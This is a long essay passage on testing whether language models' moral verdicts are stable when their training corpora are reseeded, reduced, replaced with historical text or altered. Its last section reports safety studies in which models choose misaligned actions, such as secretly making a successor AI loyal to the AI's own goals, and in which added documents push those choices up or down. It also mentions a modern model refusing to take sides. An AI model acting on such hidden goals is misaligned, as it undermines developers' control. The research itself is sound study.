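In one of their tests, 101 models predicted whether people who had been arrested would reoffend. For about half of these people, self-consistency was below 0.7, which means that at least roughly 18% of the models disagreed with the majority. For almost a quarter, the models split almost evenly. On average, the models' error rates differed relatively little between racial groups, so a researcher who checked only for that kind of unfairness would have missed these disagreements. A moral experiment should likewise report a flip rate for each question.

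Self-consistency doesn't depend on which model came first, so 2 flips in 20 and 18 flips in 20 both give a value of about 0.81. The flip rate distinguishes the two cases, and in the second it shows that the original model disagreed with most of the others.

### What a low flip rate shows

Suppose the original model accepts a basic moral claim p, and a share f of the retrained models reject it. Most realists think that such a claim is true in every possible world or in none, so altering a corpus can't change whether p is true. The share of retrained models that are mistaken is therefore f if p is true and 1 − f if p is false.

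| Flip rate | Models mistaken if p is true | Models mistaken if p is false |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 98% |
| 40% | 40% | 60% |

A flip rate of 2% shows only that the verdict is safe *if it is true*, because a false verdict that was equally stable under retraining would produce the same rate.

Interpreting a high flip rate requires fewer moral assumptions. In the second row, at least 40% of the models are mistaken whichever answer is right, provided that the question has a single right answer and the models understand it in the same way. Either the original verdict is false, or the same method could easily have produced a false one. The measurement is therefore more useful to a debunker than to a realist, because a high flip rate counts against a verdict without anyone assuming that the verdict is true or false, while a low rate reassures only people who already accept it.

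Even so, "safe if true" is a substantive result. Clarke-Doane and Baras argue that a debunker who wants to challenge the safety of moral beliefs has to cast doubt on this conditional. Explaining our moral beliefs without assuming that they are true is not enough, because it gives no reason to think that we could easily have believed something else. They allow that the situation changes if the process behind the beliefs could easily have gone differently, as some debunkers claim about human culture. Braddock, Mogensen and Sinnott-Armstrong, whom they quote, say that selection between cultural groups may "easily result in divergent moral systems". With models, an experimenter could count how often the process leads to a different verdict.

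Nor is stable error a remote possibility. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, study models that predict numbers. Their measure of disagreement, D, is the average squared difference between two models' predictions, and it obeys the identity

D = 2(E₁ + E₂ − 2E₁₂)

where E₁ and E₂ are the mean squared errors of the two models and E₁₂ is the error of a model that averages their predictions. Disagreement is small whenever averaging barely helps. If both models predict 0.9 when the correct value is 0, each has an error of 0.81, the average also has an error of 0.81, and D is zero. The paper proves that, for several common kinds of training, one can make independently trained models agree as closely as one likes, for instance by enlarging them, whether or not they become accurate. These theorems don't cover chatbots directly, but the reason behind them is general: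 models that learn equally well from the same kind of data will tend to share whatever mistakes the data encourage.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) makes a similar distinction in tests of moral judgment. It measures consistency by checking whether a model gives the same verdict when the options are reversed. It measures validity partly by checking whether the model identifies the accepted moral of classical fables, including rewritten ones. According to its subtitle, training models on moral arguments they had scored themselves made them "decisive but pliable". The validity test requires an accepted answer, and a debunker will not grant that basic moral questions have one.

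Another problem, which *Global safety* (2019) calls well documented, is that every belief in a necessary truth trivially passes a safety condition like Sosa's, since such a truth holds wherever anyone believes it. The flip rate avoids this by also counting opposite verdicts, but it can still miss a broken method. Clarke-Doane and Baras describe a man who uses a computer to find out which numbers are prime. The computer has been stuck on "prime" for the last ten numbers, all of which happened to be prime. It could not easily have answered differently about those ten, but it would have given the same answer for a composite number.

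Williamson and Pritchard, two leading defenders of safety, respond by looking at other propositions too, as in the example of the tips. Roland and Cogburn, in *Anti-Luck Epistemologies and Necessary Truths*, doubt that these repairs succeed. The advice is still good for an experimenter, because a model that calls everything wrong would have a flip rate of zero on both slavery and growing roses. The questions should therefore come in families that include some questions with the opposite answer, alongside control questions whose answers nobody disputes.

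### Which corpora are close?

Safety concerns errors that could *easily* have happened, so the altered corpora have to be close to the original in some sense. There are at least six ways to produce them, listed here roughly from the smallest change to the largest.

| Change | Example | What a flip would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| New seed | Same documents in a different order | The verdict was an accident of training |
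| Resampled documents | Different pages from the same websites | It depended on which pages someone happened to collect |
| Removed source | No posts from Reddit | It depended on one community or kind of writing |
| Changed proportions | Twice as much fiction, half as much news | It depended on emphasis |
| Replaced tradition | Christian writing replaced with Confucian writing | It depended on a culture |
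| Reversed norms | Passages that condemn cruelty now praise it | It followed whatever the text taught |

Existing models provide some evidence about the smaller changes, though not about moral verdicts. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compares ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. All 50 runs used the same collection of English text and differed only in their seeds. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across runs, apart from two outliers among the largest models, but the individual answers agreed much less. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.5 at the end of training. If the same value held for yes-or-no moral questions, with both answers equally common, two runs would disagree on about a quarter of them even if both were trained on the same unaltered text.

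A suitable set of models already exists for studying removed sources and changed proportions. For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 corpora, at 14 sizes and with three seeds each, to test whether results from small models can predict which corpus is best for a larger one. Some of the corpora are versions of the same collection with Reddit, computer code or another source left out. Others mix two collections in proportions of 25, 50 or 75%. The tests did not include moral dilemmas, but the models are public, so anyone could add them. The version without Reddit would be an interesting place to start, because Reddit contains a lot of everyday moral argument.

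The experiment can't determine which retrained models count as close to the original, and a verdict's safety depends on that choice. If even models trained on reversed corpora count, almost no verdict that depends on text will be safe. But most of a large model's confident verdicts may well be safe if only models retrained with new seeds count.

This is the generality problem again, in a form an experimenter can't avoid. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998), Conee and Feldman raised it against the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. In their example, Smith looks out of the window and sees a maple tree. The process that produces her belief is an instance of seeing, of classifying a tree by its leaves, and of forming a belief indoors in the daytime. Each type has its own reliability, and the theory doesn't specify which one determines whether her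 belief is justified. Conee and Feldman require a solution to be principled, to match plausible judgments about which beliefs are justified, and not to bring in justification under another name. They consider the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak".

Choosing how broadly to describe the method is a problem for models too, even though the code specifies a training run completely. A run on a given corpus is also an instance of training on web pages and of training on human writing, and the code doesn't determine which of these types counts as the method. On the narrowest description, the method includes the exact corpus and the exact seed. Every repetition then gives the same model, so the flip rate is zero and every verdict is safe if true. Clarke-Doane and Baras concede that one can always describe methods so that our moral beliefs come out unsafe, or so that they come out safe if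 true.

The literature on safety also doesn't supply a measure of how close two possible worlds are. According to the encyclopedia, worlds with a different past can count as close, so an experimenter can at least use corpora with a different history. Williamson holds that whether two cases are similar enough depends partly on whether we are inclined to say that the person knows. An experimenter can't use that test here without first deciding whether anyone has moral knowledge.

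Conee and Feldman compare choosing the relevant type case by case to explaining horse races by saying that "the suitable type" of horse wins, then deciding what makes a horse suitable after seeing the winner. An experimenter could make the same mistake by choosing the distance after seeing the flip rates. A better approach would be to fix several distances in advance and publish all the results. Some comparisons might then hold on any reasonable description of the method. For example, if verdicts about assisted dying flip more often than verdicts about torture at every distance, they are less stable whichever distance is relevant.

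### A few planted documents

The number of altered documents is a poor measure of distance, because a small change in one direction can matter more than a large random one. Suppose a corpus has a billion documents, of which 1,400 say it is wrong to read a dead relative's diary and 600 say it is fine. Suppose also, for simplicity, that a model trained on the corpus gives the majority answer.

If the experimenter draws a new random sample of such documents, the share that says "wrong" will typically move by about one percentage point from 70%, and it will practically never fall below half. But if someone adds 1,000 documents that all say it is fine, only a millionth of the corpus, the majority reverses, 1,600 to 1,400. The planted documents have a larger effect because they all push the same way, whereas random changes mostly cancel out. Planting works best on questions that few people write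 about; reversing a verdict on murder would take far more text. A person who knows how the experimenter will phrase the question can also write documents to match.

If planting 1,000 documents in the corpus reverses the verdict about the diary, the verdict is unsafe only if someone could easily have planted them. Pritchard's account of luck might suggest that the small size of the change is enough. He says that someone whom a sniper's bullet misses by a centimeter is luckier than someone whom it misses by a meter, because less would have had to change for it to hit. But in his example the sniper has already fired. Although 1,000 documents are very little text, they could not easily have been planted if nobody has any interest in what people think about diaries, as they could on a question that governments or advertisers care about. An experimenter should therefore report the flip rate under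 random changes, the smallest deliberate change that reverses the verdict, and how likely anyone is to make that change.

### An example with invented numbers

A hypothetical experiment has 20 retrained models for each of the six kinds of change, 120 in all. The three questions are whether it is wrong to torture an animal for fun, to break a promise to a dying friend because keeping it is a nuisance, and to help a terminally ill patient die at the patient's request. All the numbers in the table are made up.

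| Change | Torture: flips in 20 | Promise: flips in 20 | Assisted dying: flips in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New seed | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Resampled documents | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Religious writing removed | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Changed proportions | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Replaced tradition | 1 | 5 | 12 |
| Reversed norms | 18 | 17 | 15 |

The verdict on torture looks very stable until someone replaces a whole tradition, but 20 runs are not many. If the true flip rate is f, the probability of seeing no flips in 20 independent runs is (1 − f)²⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

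f = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

So 0 flips in 20 runs is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true flip rate of almost 14%. Lowering this limit to 5% would take 59 runs without a flip, and lowering it to 1% would take 299. Pooling the first four rows would give 80 runs and a limit of about 3.7%, but that limit would apply only to a method broad enough to cover all four kinds of change. Asking more questions doesn't solve the problem, because every question goes to the same 20 models, and one outlier can flip on many questions at once.

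The assisted dying column has a similar weakness. There are three flips with new seeds and nine with religious writing removed. If the removal made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 8% of the time. This result would justify running more models, but it would not yet show that the original verdict depended on religious writing.

Philosophers also disagree about how many flips a safe verdict may have. The encyclopedia contrasts Williamson, who allows no false belief in any close case, with Pritchard, who allows none in the closest cases but a few in those slightly further off. Suppose the verdict on promises is true, new seeds are the closest cases, and the next three rows are slightly further off. The verdict then fails Williamson's condition, because it flipped at least once in each of those three rows, but it may pass Pritchard's. No finite number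 of runs could show that a verdict passes Williamson's condition, since the next run might always flip it.

### Cost and cheaper substitutes

Training 120 large models from scratch would be extremely expensive. *Pythia* (2023) reports training only one copy of each model in its family because 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million in computing. *PolyPythias* later added seeds to this family, but only for models with up to 410 million weights.

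Small models are the obvious substitute. The computing needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of weights times the number of word-parts it reads. Magnusson and colleagues increased both together, so training one of their models with a billion weights takes about as much computing as training 44 with 150 million. When they compared two corpora at 150 million weights, the one that produced the better model also did so at a billion in about 80% of cases. However, this figure is for average scores on ten tests. The test probably closest to moral judgment, which covers reasoning about social situations, was among those they found hard to predict at every size.

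Small models may also be less stable than large ones. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models trained with different seeds assign to the next word. These predictions first converged and then diverged sharply. Later in training, the larger models slowly converged again, but the smaller ones never did. The models also agreed less on rare words than on common ones, and less on content words than on function words such as "the" and "of". Since "cruel" and "unjust" are content words, moral vocabulary may be among the less stable parts of a small model. Shaw and colleagues likewise found that an irrelevant story could greatly shift one small model's judgments, even in clear moral cases. A flip rate from small models could therefore greatly overstate how easily a large model's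 verdict would change.

Another way to save money is to keep one pretrained model and vary only the fine-tuning, but this probably has the opposite bias. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined seven models that had been through pretraining only. Their internal activity distinguished language about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity in all 35 combinations of model and category. Later training strengthened or weakened this structure but did not create it. An experimenter who varies only the fine-tuning therefore leaves in place much of what the model learned about morality from the original corpus, and may find few flips for that reason.

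Fine-tuning also adds noise. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned models on the same instructions with three different random seeds and measured their cognitive biases (systematic errors in reasoning). For some biases, one seed produced a score near zero and another a much higher one. Scores averaged over the seeds closely matched those of the fully fine-tuned original model. If moral verdicts vary as much, one fine-tuned copy per altered dataset would be too few.

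The easiest method requires no training. OLMo 2 is a model with published training text, which researchers can search for phrases from the model's answers. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports such a search for 26,382 answers to moral questions in English. Only about 3.1% of the words and word-parts in the answers belonged to passages that matched the training text exactly, and 96.4% of the matching documents came from pretraining. Matches appeared mostly in the reasoning rather than in the final decisions, and the overlap was almost the same for correct and incorrect answers. These results make it unlikely that the model was mostly repeating memorized moral judgments.

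But Farid and colleagues point out that a match doesn't show that a document caused a verdict. A verdict may depend on thousands of documents that share no phrase with the answer, and it might stay the same even if an experimenter removed every document that shares one. Tracing is more useful for deciding which sources to remove before retraining. More than 90% of the documents matched to English answers came from a single huge collection of web pages, so the experimenter would first have to divide that collection by website or topic.

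## What moral judgments do models form when trained on texts of other periods and traditions?

Replacing one culture's writing with another's is among the larger changes an experimenter could make to a corpus. The closest researchers have come is training models on old text. They did this to study history, language or people's attitudes, so any bearing on debunking arguments is an inference. Old text does have one advantage over text invented for an experiment, since we know that people could have written it.

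### The Moral Choice Machine

In an early experiment, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020), in *The Moral Choice Machine*, compared the moral associations in texts from different periods. They used a sentence encoder, a network that turns each sentence into a vector (here a list of 512 numbers) so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. An encoder can't write an answer, so they measured whether a question lay closer to "yes" or to "no". Let q be the vector for a question such as "Should I kill people?", a the vector for "Yes, I should" and b the vector for "No, I should not". The bias score is

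bias = cos(q, a) − cos(q, b)

where cos, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the question had a similarity of 0.60 to "yes" and 0.66 to "no", for example, the score would be −0.06. They averaged the score over ten phrasings, such as "Is it okay to...?"

They then retrained the encoder on one body of text at a time and ranked the same actions again. The texts were Reuters news from 1987, 1996–97 and 2008–09, books going back to 1510, and a combined set of four religious books and the constitutions of 193 countries.

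Some rankings differed between the sets of texts. In the two older sets of news, marrying and becoming a good parent were among the most positive actions. By 2008–09 both had dropped, though they were still positive, while going to work and to school had risen. Eating meat became less positive over the same period. Going to church ranked eleventh in the religious and constitutional texts, which also favored trusting strangers, unlike the books and the news. Killing people and stealing money were extremely negative in all the texts.

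Schramowski and colleagues started each time from an encoder that had already learned from modern websites, so the low score for killing may be left over from that earlier training. Their method therefore doesn't support the conclusion that judgments about killing are stable while those about marriage change. The changes in score are also hard to interpret. The 1987 news had only about 107,000 sentences, against 231 million for the nineteenth-century books, and some of the actions never appeared in it. The scores for those actions changed anyway, so a new score for an action doesn't show that anyone in 1987 had written about it.

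The score itself is unreliable too. "Harm people" scored −0.058, one of the most negative results. "Harm good people" scored −0.035, and putting seven flattering adjectives in front of "people" raised the score to +0.019. Schramowski and colleagues also found that the scores of 100 verbs correlated at 0.73 with a separate measure of how close each verb lies to pleasant or unpleasant words. They took this as evidence that text carries social norms, but the correlation and the effect of the adjectives together suggest that the score partly measures how pleasant the words are. Before any retraining, the encoder also gave eating animal products a lower score than killing people, and put torturing prisoners among its 25 most positive actions.

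### Models trained only on old text

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models from scratch on text from before a chosen date, which in principle removes the problem of leftover modern training. The largest of these models is probably talkie-1930 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). It has 13 billion weights, and its corpus contains 260 billion tokens (words and word-parts) of English published before 1931, from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, a collection of web pages. According to talkie-lm's release page, the twin has the same architecture and took the same amount of computing to train, and is meant for controlled comparisons between old and modern models.

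That is close to what a test of moral verdicts would need, but Levine and colleagues report no moral results for either model, though they warn that talkie reflects the values of its texts and can offend people. They compared the two models on knowledge, arithmetic and language understanding, and tested whether models like talkie could learn to write simple computer programs from examples.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, don't report moral verdicts either. Their model has 7.24 billion weights and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text dated 1700 to 1913, almost 98% of it from one collection of Harvard library books. They warn that social values from after 1913 may have leaked into the model, and that this is hard to detect because someone has to draw out particular answers and judge them. Some factual leaks were easier to find. The model had information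 about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, for instance, because catalogues sometimes date a whole series of volumes by its first year. A misdated volume that discusses such a law could also contain the moral arguments for it.

In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained small Polish models, with 47 to 349 million weights, on text from 1800 to 1918. They provide some evidence about moral content, though it concerns prejudice rather than moral verdicts. When Kocur prompted the two larger models with "The Jewish question in Galicia", both continued it as a newspaper column. One produced the stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The other imitated a population study and invented its statistics.

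That prompt invited a hostile answer, so Kocur also tried 2,577 openings that mentioned no national, ethnic or religious group. The largest model mentioned such a group in 320 of its continuations (12.42%). Kocur read 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced. If that share holds for the rest, a little over 1% of all the continuations were prejudiced, but because Kocur read so few, the true figure could be a third of that or more than double. Using five modern language models as judges did not help, because their rates differed by a factor of 6.3.

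Even a better count would not measure moral judgments. When a model continues a newspaper column in the style of its period, the result shows what such columns were like, but not whether the model would call it wrong to bar a Jewish neighbor from public office. Nobody seems to have asked it that question.

### Twelve questions for a model from 1930

The most direct moral results come from a study of people. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) tested whether talking to the 1930 model talkie would change the common belief that people used to be more moral. They randomly assigned 240 participants in the United States and Britain to talkie or GPT-5.5, a modern OpenAI model, and asked them to predict their assigned model's moral verdicts. Participants assigned to talkie lowered their rating of how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and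 good from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. With GPT-5.5, the rating fell only slightly, from 5.54 to 5.39.

For this experiment, they first collected verdicts from both models. They took twelve questions from old opinion surveys, on subjects such as contraception, the death penalty, interracial marriage and whether a married woman should have a job if her husband can support her. They turned each question into an unfinished sentence without moral words, had the model complete it with a one-word judgment, and asked for the reason in a second request. For each question, they drew 25 answers at random, plus one made up of the model's most probable words, then picked a clear answer to show participants, generally one on the majority's side.

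The wording of the prompts mattered a great deal. Talkie responded to "for a woman to end a pregnancy" as if it meant giving birth, so the word "deliberately" had to be added. When prompted for a reason with the word "because", it repeated its verdict instead of giving one.

The two models took opposite sides on ten of the twelve questions. The same share of all moral verdicts wouldn't necessarily change with the date of the corpus, because the questions were all contested, and four came from a survey whose questions the researchers had ranked by how far public opinion had moved. GPT-5.5 also refused to take a side in 94 of 300 trial answers, so the researchers forced it to choose one, which may explain some of the contrast.

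They describe the answers to two questions, about euthanasia and the physical punishment of children, as two-sided. Twenty-five sampled answers are too few to show whether the model approves more often than not in such cases. If 14 of them approve, the model's true rate of approval could be anywhere from about 37% to 73%.

It is also uncertain how well talkie represents the opinions of its time. Yakura and colleagues compared its verdicts with the oldest available polls, from 1936 to 1969, and it agreed with the majority of respondents on five of eight questions. Tossing a coin would do at least that well 36% of the time. The polls are all later than the corpus, so the mismatches might reflect changes in opinion, but they might also reflect errors by the model or differences between what people thought and what they published.

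### What a fair comparison requires

Yakura and colleagues set out four requirements for drawing valid conclusions from experiments on models trained on texts from the past. They wrote the requirements for studies of how people respond to such models, but the requirements also apply to studies of the models' own moral judgments.

| Requirement | What it asks | What it would mean for a test of verdicts |
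|---|---|---|
| Historical grounding | What texts does the model rest on, and whom do they represent? | A verdict reflects surviving print, which may differ from what most people believed |
| Temporal integrity | Does the cutoff hold for the whole finished system? | Fine-tuning must not bring back modern values |
| Interaction specification | What did participants encounter, and who chose it? | The wording and the choice of answers must not create the contrast |
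| Comparative attribution | What does the comparison hold constant? | The two models should differ in date and in as little else as possible |

Their own comparison falls well short of the last requirement, as they acknowledge. GPT-5.5 differs from talkie in size, training, style and ability, as well as in the date of its text. They say that no available model differs from an old one only in its cutoff, and they suggest the modern twin as a closer match. The twin removes the differences in design and computing, but at least three other differences remain.

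Scanning errors can also make talkie's answers differ from its twin's. Every text in talkie's corpus came from paper, and the software that converts page images into text makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on such text reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same pages with the same amount of computing. Simple cleaning of the text raised this to about 70%. Talkie therefore probably learned less from its training than its twin did, even though both used equal computing. A weaker model gives more erratic answers, and some of these will differ from the twin's for reasons unrelated to what people thought in 1930.

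The kind of writing differs too, because web pages include much casual argument by people who would never have been published in 1930. According to the blog post *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, when talkie is asked to invent characters, it tends to produce physicians, journalists and gentlemen, often in London. If talkie disapproves of married women working, this might show that attitudes have changed since 1930, or only that few working wives were published.

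The third difference is the amount of usable text. The twins have the same design and were trained with the same amount of computing, so they must have processed roughly the same number of tokens. But a model learns less from a garbled sentence than from a clean one, and a subject that books and newspapers avoided, such as same-sex relationships, may hardly appear in the old corpus.

An experimenter could reduce these differences by building a better twin. They would take modern newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions in the same proportions as talkie's corpus, print them, scan them with the same old software, clean them in the same way and train the twin on the result. Yakura and colleagues propose another option, a series of models with cutoffs spread over a century. If a verdict changed steadily from one cutoff to the next while the quality of the scans stayed the same, the scans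 would be unlikely to explain the change. Ranke-4B, which Luo and colleagues describe as a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, is a start on such a series.

Temporal integrity is also a problem for talkie, which has learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Modern AI also influenced its conversational version, which was trained on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 and had its answers graded by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yakura and colleagues are inconsistent about which version they used, since one appendix refers to an instruction-tuned model and another says the model had no such tuning. The difference matters a lot for a test of moral verdicts, because a grader that scores polite, helpful answers highly may also score modern moral answers highly. It is safer to compare the two models as they were after pretraining, by having them complete sentences.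 Luo and colleagues limited the influence of modern AI in another way, by fine-tuning their 1913 model on answers made up almost entirely of words from the old passages on which the answers were based.

### Why fine-tuning a modern model is a weaker test

Fine-tuning an existing model on old books would be much cheaper. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) suggest testing whether a group of writers changed opinions about marriage by fine-tuning models with and without those writers' works and comparing the results. This experiment is very close to a test of a historical debunking argument.

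One study tested whether a modern model can sound like a writer from 1905 to 1914. Showing GPT-4o as many as 20 examples of period prose didn't work. Fine-tuning its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, on about 2,000 passages worked well enough to fool a program that estimates when a text was written. Expert readers were harder to fool. In a separate test, they saw four answers to a question and had to pick out the one that came from a real book of the period. They chose it 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time.

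In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared models, including talkie and its twin. They tested whether a model gives a higher probability to a real answer from a text of 1831 to 1930 than to wrong or anachronistic ones. Some questions required filling a gap in a text, and others required a short passage from a particular point of view, such as what an Indian nationalist historian would have written in 1922 about the origins of Western education in India.

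| Model | Gaps filled correctly | Passages chosen correctly |
|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | 39.5% | 24.9% |
| talkie's modern twin | 18.2% | 13.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 36.2% | 14.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, not fine-tuned | 8.6% | 9.5% |

Fine-tuning made Qwen, a modern model, almost as good as talkie at filling gaps. It helped much less with the passages, where the answer depends on a writer's outlook. Talkie has nearly twice as many weights as this Qwen model, but size probably isn't the main reason it does better on the passages, since an untuned Qwen with 72 billion weights scored only 8.8% on them. These questions don't measure moral verdicts, but the results suggest that a model can learn a period's language more easily than its views.

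This makes the results of fine-tuning hard to interpret, whichever verdict the model gives. If a fine-tuned model still condemns child labor, the old books may have supported that verdict, or it may have survived from the modern training. If the model starts to defend child labor, it may have learned this from the old books. But its original training also included much modern writing about the past, so the old-fashioned prose may have prompted it to imitate what people today think the Victorians believed. A model that has never been trained on modern text would not have learned that stereotype.

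### What moved and unmoved verdicts would say about safety

Suppose someone built a well-matched pair of models, trained several copies of each, and found that the old and modern models agreed about murder and theft but disagreed about married women's work. The verdict on murder would then not depend on anything written after 1930. If that verdict is true, it is safe against this particular change, though the two corpora share much human history.

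If the question of married women's work has a single right answer, at least one of the models would be mistaken about it. A debunker could say that this makes the modern verdict unsafe, because the same kind of training on other text that people really wrote leads to the opposite verdict. This follows only if the 1930 corpus counts as close to the modern one, and a realist has a good reason to deny that. Early twentieth-century encyclopedias often attributed beriberi, a disease caused by a lack of vitamin B1, to a fungal infection. A model trained on them would probably repeat the mistake, but this wouldn't make today's belief about beriberi unsafe, since today's belief rests on evidence that people didn't have then. The realist can say that the modern corpus likewise contains another century of moral argument and experience. The debunker will answer that in medicine we can show, without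 relying on the later view itself, that it is better supported.

The reasons talkie gave for its verdicts complicate this further, because they are predictions that could be false. It called hitting a misbehaving child justifiable because it "prevents him from doing worse", and marriages between people of different races "unsuccessful" because of disharmony. If talkie reached its verdicts through such beliefs, the two models might share a basic principle about harm and disagree only about the facts. The flips would then concern derivative moral claims, and would be little evidence about whether the basic principle is safe from debunking. An experimenter could check whether the models still disagree when the question states that the child's behavior doesn't improve, or that the couple are happy. This check would be more informative than talkie's stated reasons, which may have been made up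 after the verdict, since the researchers asked for them separately.

Nobody can yet say, even roughly, which moral verdicts change with the training text and which stay the same. The evidence that verdicts on killing and stealing stay the same comes from an encoder that kept its modern training. Verdicts did change in a model trained from scratch, but the researchers tested it on twelve questions they had chosen because they are contested. Neither study reports flip rates across several seeds, so some of the changes could be due to chance in training.

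Researchers have explored other traditions less than other periods. The Moral Choice Machine's religious set mixed the Bible, the Quran, a Buddhist text and the Book of Mormon with modern constitutions, all in English, so it can't separate the effect of one tradition from that of another. The models trained from scratch learned from English and Polish printed texts, most of them from societies with a Christian majority. A model trained only on classical Chinese texts, for example, would be a better test of whether a moral verdict depends on culture.

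## What happens when moral content is added, removed or reversed in training?

A library from 1930 differs from the modern web in many ways, any of which might explain why a verdict changed. Several recent experiments instead changed only a small, known part of the training data. Most come from AI safety research and measure what a model does, or says it would do, so they are only indirect evidence about what it judges right.

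### Adding and removing stories about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether models behave badly partly because they were trained on so much text about AI behaving badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens that included longer and higher-quality documents, a stage developers call midtraining. One model was trained on this text unchanged. For another, they filtered out most documents about AI, around 9% of the total, and replaced them with repeats of other documents. Two more models were trained on the unfiltered text plus a small share, about 1%, of generated documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

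The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each offering two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can give it the goals its developers specified, or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The second choice is *misaligned*, meaning it goes against what developers and users want from an AI. The generated documents described situations similar to those in the 2,671 questions drawn from articles, with roughly 2,800 documents of each kind for each of these questions. The other questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

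| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model tests the premise that models make these choices only because of what people write about AI. Removing the documents cut misaligned choices by about a third on the article questions and by almost half on the textbook questions, but many remained, so this explanation is probably incomplete. Adding documents shows what text can make a model choose, but something else may have caused the original model's choices.

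The questions test a model's answers about how an AI assistant would act, so none of this measures its judgment of what is right. Someone who has read a thousand reports of corrupt officials will expect the next official to take a bribe, without thinking that bribery is fine. Similarly, many stories about honest AIs in a model's training text are testimony that AIs are honest, and a good predictor should respond to it.

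The averages also hide flips. Suppose that each model gives one fixed answer to every question, and that two models make the misaligned choice on shares a and b of the questions. The share d on which they disagree can be anything in the range

|a − b| ≤ d ≤ min(a + b, 2 − a − b)

The ordinary model and the one with bad examples both score 40% on the textbook questions, so they could disagree on anywhere from none to 80% of them. On the article questions, one scores 45% and the other 9%, so they must disagree on between 36% and 54%. Each version had only one seed, so chance may account for some of the disagreement.

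Later training can reverse the direction of an effect. After identical fine-tuning, the model trained with good examples still made far fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one (9% against 34% when both were told to be helpful, harmless and honest). But the model trained with bad examples now also made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one.

### Adding moral commentary

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, came closer to changing moral content. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens and inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of the documents. Another model wrote the comments, which assessed each document against a list of principles. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added only 0.55% to the training text. The researchers then fine-tuned all versions in the same way, on answers written in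 the spirit of the comments.

The test used dilemmas unlike anything the comments targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must choose between reporting this and keeping the drug available to patients. Across many such choices, models that had seen the comments throughout pretraining put truthfulness and justice first. Models trained without comments put learning and creativity first, as did a model trained without harmful documents. The models with early comments also chose fewer of the options that count as risky in the test.

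Another version was trained on exactly the same tokens as the version with comments throughout, but with all the comments at the end of pretraining, and its priorities did not shift. So the distance between two corpora must depend on the order of their texts as well as on which texts they contain. The late version also can't be treated as just another random seed, because a random shuffle would almost never put every comment at the end. Tice and colleagues found that timing mattered much less. After fine-tuning, their models made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time when good examples appeared throughout training, and 15.2% when they appeared only in the last 1%. Their test questions were much closer to the added documents, which may explain why their result differs.

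The advantage of early over late comments on risky choices also varied with model size. It was about 4 percentage points for a smaller model trained on 100 billion tokens and 19 points for the larger one. Small models may therefore understate the effect of changing the corpus, even if they exaggerate the effect of chance.

Other researchers have added one value to a finished model. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 generated documents that linked AI with compassion for animals. On 26 questions about animal welfare it scored 77%, against 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. (The documents also contained far more text, 5.12 million tokens against 0.19 million, so the format may not be the reason.)

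The documents portrayed attention to animal welfare as making institutions more efficient and innovative, but never stated that anyone ought to care about animals. The model may have learned the non-moral claim that caring for animals benefits institutions and combined it with principles it already had. In that case, the experiment changed derivative moral judgments and provides little evidence about whether basic ones are safe.

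The effect was also temporary and had disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that later training on helpful answers weakened the added compassion, while training on computer code preserved it.

*MoralReason* (2025) describes a more direct attempt to change moral decisions, using training material that applied particular ethical theories to 680 ambiguous scenarios. Training on utilitarian reasoning raised a score for agreement with utilitarianism by 0.757 on new scenarios, and training on deontological reasoning, which judges acts by moral rules, raised the corresponding score by 0.450. Where the two theories conflict and only one answer is right, at least one of the models is wrong.

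### Editing one judgment at a time

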